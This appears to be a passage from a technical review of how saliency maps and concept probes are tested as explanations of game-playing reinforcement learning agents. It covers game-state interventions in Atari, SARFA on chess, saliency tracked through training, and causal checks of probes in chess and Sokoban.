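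In another test, Pálsson started from positions in which the player to move was slightly ahead and removed that player's least salient pieces one after another. LIME and Shapley value sampling preserved the player's winning chances longest. Occlusion and the gradient method did notably worse. Occlusion probably did worse because, unlike LIME and Shapley value sampling, it misses pieces that can replace each other, like the two knights in the chess puzzle.

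These maps explain only the network's estimate of the position, but the agent also searches ahead when it plays. If the network overlooks a dangerous piece that the search later finds, a map faithful to the network would give that piece little saliency and do poorly on a test based on winning games.

The same procedure could test maps that explain a chosen move. The program would remove pieces one by one, starting with the least salient, and record when the agent first changes its move rather than who wins. This test could include SARFA, and it would give no built-in advantage to a map that explained only the state value.

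## Checking claims drawn from saliency maps by changing the game

A saliency map can do well on the insertion and parameter-randomization tests and still lead people to a wrong conclusion about the agent. The map shows where altering the screen changes the agent's outputs. People usually want to know more, such as whether a Breakout agent aims the ball at the tunnel in the bricks. High saliency around the tunnel fits that explanation, but it also fits an agent that reacts to any gap on the left of the screen, or one that has memorised a series of moves and uses the gap to track where it is in the series. Moving the tunnel would help tell these agents apart, because only an agent that aims at tunnels in general should aim at the new one.

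In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran tests of this kind on Atari agents and concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them.

### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent, 46 claims in all. All 46 treat a salient region as something the agent focuses on, and 40 also explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, including their conclusion that the Pong agent had exploited the game's predictability. The list shows no separate test for any of these eight.

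Annasamy and Sycara made two of the three tested claims. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route the agent had followed in training, and it went past without eating the pellet. They also inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as before, and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that an agent steering a submarine in Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for oxygen. They ran it several times, and it mostly died of suffocation.

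Some claims are too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues call this claim unfalsifiable, but a more specific version would be testable. If an agent confuses divers with enemies, it should shoot at both equally often.

They recommend that a claim specify which objects are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. In the Breakout example, the claim is that the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, they reason, moving the tunnel should leave the saliency around it much the same.

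### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues moved objects using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games with adjustable settings. Toybox changes the position of an enemy or a wall in the game's internal state, and the game then draws the screen by its usual rules. A blur, by contrast, changes the pixels directly and can produce a screen that the game would never draw.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
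|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring a patch |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the bricks |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the player |

A "fat-hand" change alters something relevant besides its target. For example, teleporting the player towards one enemy also changes the player's distance from every other enemy, so a change in the agent's behaviour could have several causes.

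The agents played Breakout and Amidar, in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues trained them with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The team made three kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and the object maps of Iyer and colleagues. They didn't test SARFA, which appeared at the same conference.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

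The tunnel's saliency weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so closeness to it might have explained this. They also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern still didn't reappear around the tunnel. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

This is good evidence that the agent has no general rule of aiming at tunnels. It is weaker evidence that the agent doesn't aim at the tunnel it usually digs, because a network could learn to aim at only one side of the wall. The agent may never have seen a tunnel in the new position, even though the game can draw one anywhere.

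The experiment also measured saliency rather than where the ball went. A more direct test would be to let the agent play on from each altered state and count how often the ball enters the tunnel.

### Changing the score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. This may be because the agent uses the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways and recorded the agent's reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 time steps, averaged over 50 runs. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

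| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Blur map |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 |

All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some extent, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score changed over time in nearly the same way as in the ordinary game. The maps therefore gave little sign of how much worse the agent was playing.

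The paper describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but its own table shows that three of the four are significant. The p-values are probably too small, since they match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent. The correlations are also weak. Even at the largest, 0.27, one variable accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other.

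The maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score display, since altering it made the agent play worse. But they didn't show why. The agent might have used the score to follow a route, or unfamiliar numbers might have disrupted the network.

### Moving enemies in Amidar

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which would make sense if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues first measured the correlation between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation means closer enemies are more salient.

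| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would match the published p-value of 0.35. With that correction, only enemy 4 fits the hypothesis on the object maps.

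Atrey and colleagues report no correlation on the blur maps either, but in ordinary play all five correlations are negative and statistically significant. Moving the enemies removes this pattern for all but enemy 1. Distance is probably not the main cause, then, and both distance and saliency may depend on something else, such as where the player is in the maze. Someone who watched only ordinary games could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from the blur maps.

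For the gradient maps, the paper gives a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 for every enemy that was moved. These can't both be right, so that part of the experiment isn't usable evidence.

As in Breakout, the experiment didn't measure the claimed behaviour, avoiding collisions. An agent might respond to an enemy that can reach it and ignore a closer one in a separate passage. Placing enemies in the agent's path and recording whether it turned away would test the claim.

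### What comparing actions could and couldn't fix

Atrey and colleagues didn't test SARFA, so we can only infer from its formula how it would probably perform. It should help when a region is salient only because it affects the state value. If blurring the Amidar score shifted every move's Q-value equally, SARFA would give the score no saliency. If the blur lowered only the chosen move's Q-value, the score would stay on the map, and an observer could tell that the display affected the choice of move, but not why.

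SARFA may not distinguish between different reasons an agent uses an object. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that saliency maps of Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles. An agent might watch the opponent's paddle to aim past it, or to infer the ball's height if the opponent follows the ball. In both cases, covering the opponent's paddle could lower the chosen move's Q-value by the same amount and leave the other moves' Q-values unchanged, so SARFA would give the paddle the same score.

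Changing the game could tell the two explanations apart. If the opponent stood still at the edge of the screen, an agent that aims past it should win more easily, while an agent that uses it to locate the ball should start to miss. The 2025 paper uses simplified games because people do at least as well on them as on the originals, so a fall in an agent's score suggests that it had learned a shortcut. The paper makes the changes with *HackAtari* (2024), a tool that offers 50 variations on 16 Atari games.

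The objection to unnatural screens applies to SARFA's Atari maps but much less to its chess maps. Removing a chess piece changes the game state itself, so each score comes from a small experiment on the game. The experiment often changes more than intended (a "fat-hand" intervention), though, because removing a pawn can also open a line for a rook. SARFA's formula doesn't depend on how the altered state was made, so one could also alter the Atari states with Toybox.

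Even so, a SARFA score describes one choice in one state, while a claim that an agent aims at tunnels or avoids enemies covers many states. Testing such a claim requires changing the tunnels or enemies and watching what the agent does.

### Tracking saliency during training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues combine saliency maps with behavioural tests in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each object and track the totals through training. They use "attention" to mean this saliency, not the attention weights inside some networks.

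Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, applied in two stages. The program first computes how much each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the output, then how much of each unit's relevance comes from each object:

h(o) = average over frames of Σ R(k) × R(k,o), summed over the most relevant units k.

R(k) is the relevance of unit k to the output, and R(k,o) is the part of that unit's relevance that falls on object o. If two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ball accounts for half of the first and a quarter of the second, the ball's relevance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. The program uses the same 50 labelled frames throughout training, so any change in the profile comes from changes in the network's weights.

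Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. The bricks received about 60% of the saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost their entire score when the bricks changed colour, while the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO on the ordinary game, so comparing their scores there would not have revealed this weakness.

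Part of the difference seems to come from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. Larger buffers raised the bricks' share of the saliency from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

The colour test supports the claim that these agents depend on how the bricks look. It doesn't show whether they aim at tunnels. Testing that would require moving the tunnel and watching where the ball goes.

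The second experiment used versions of Pong that looked alike but gave different rewards. A second ball became more salient than the original when hitting it earned points. It was less salient than the original when hitting it earned nothing, but it kept some saliency. Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents went for the more salient ball more often, even when the balls' colours were swapped. Agents trained with the worthless ball still sometimes went for it.

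A third experiment, with a simulated arm that presses buttons, is less conclusive. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher for agents trained with moving buttons. Beylier and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the original agents had overfitted to the fixed positions. However, the reported comparison is between agents trained on different tasks. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test.

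The profiles are better for comparing agents than for comparing objects. Doubling the size of the ball in Pong raised its saliency even before the network was trained. People have to define the objects in advance, and a relation such as the distance between two objects is hard to label. The profiles also don't explain why the agent chose one action over another, because they cover the network's output as a whole.

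### Concept probes

Saliency maps remain the most common way of showing which features led to an agent's action. Saulières counts 54 works on feature importance, and 32 of them use saliency maps. Ten of these, including SARFA, use perturbations. He thinks saliency maps work only for agents whose state is an image, but SARFA's chess maps need only a list of pieces.

Another limitation is that an agent may have learned things that aren't located in any one part of the state. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), argue that scores for input features don't readily apply to complicated concepts and make it easy for people to see what they expect. One such concept in chess is having two bishops when the opponent doesn't. A saliency map can shade both bishops, but it can't show whether the network has learned the value of the pair.

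A concept probe tests whether the network's activations contain this information. Researchers record one layer's activations for many positions and train a small model, the probe, to predict from them whether the concept is present. If half the positions contain the concept, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, and 100% means the probe is right about every position.

A probe's high accuracy doesn't establish that the network uses the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this by retraining Stockfish's neural network without the positions that contained a given concept. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. Leaving out positions where only one side had a bishop pair weakened the network by 21.7 Elo points, while leaving out the equivalent positions for knights weakened it by 10.0. Probes of the normal network had nearly identical accuracy for the two concepts,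 so their accuracy didn't reflect this twofold difference.

Comparing the probe's accuracy on the normal and restricted networks worked better. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlation with the loss in playing strength rose from 0.73 to 0.92. The study covered only six concepts, so both figures are very uncertain. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and it may remove other useful knowledge along with the concept.

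A test that takes less work is to change the activations that a probe reads and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes such a test on an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Most of the probes had little causal effect. The probe for the direction a box would move had a strong effect, but the probe for the agent's own direction had only a mild one, even though it predicted that direction fairly well.

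Other probes of a Sokoban agent have passed this kind of test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when researchers added the patterns found by their probes to the agent's activations, so that the network represented a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed as they had predicted. They compared the effect with that of random patterns of similar size to check that it didn't come merely from disturbing the network. Researchers could similarly add the pattern for a bishop pair to Stockfish's activations and record whether the engine exchanged a bishop for a knight less often.
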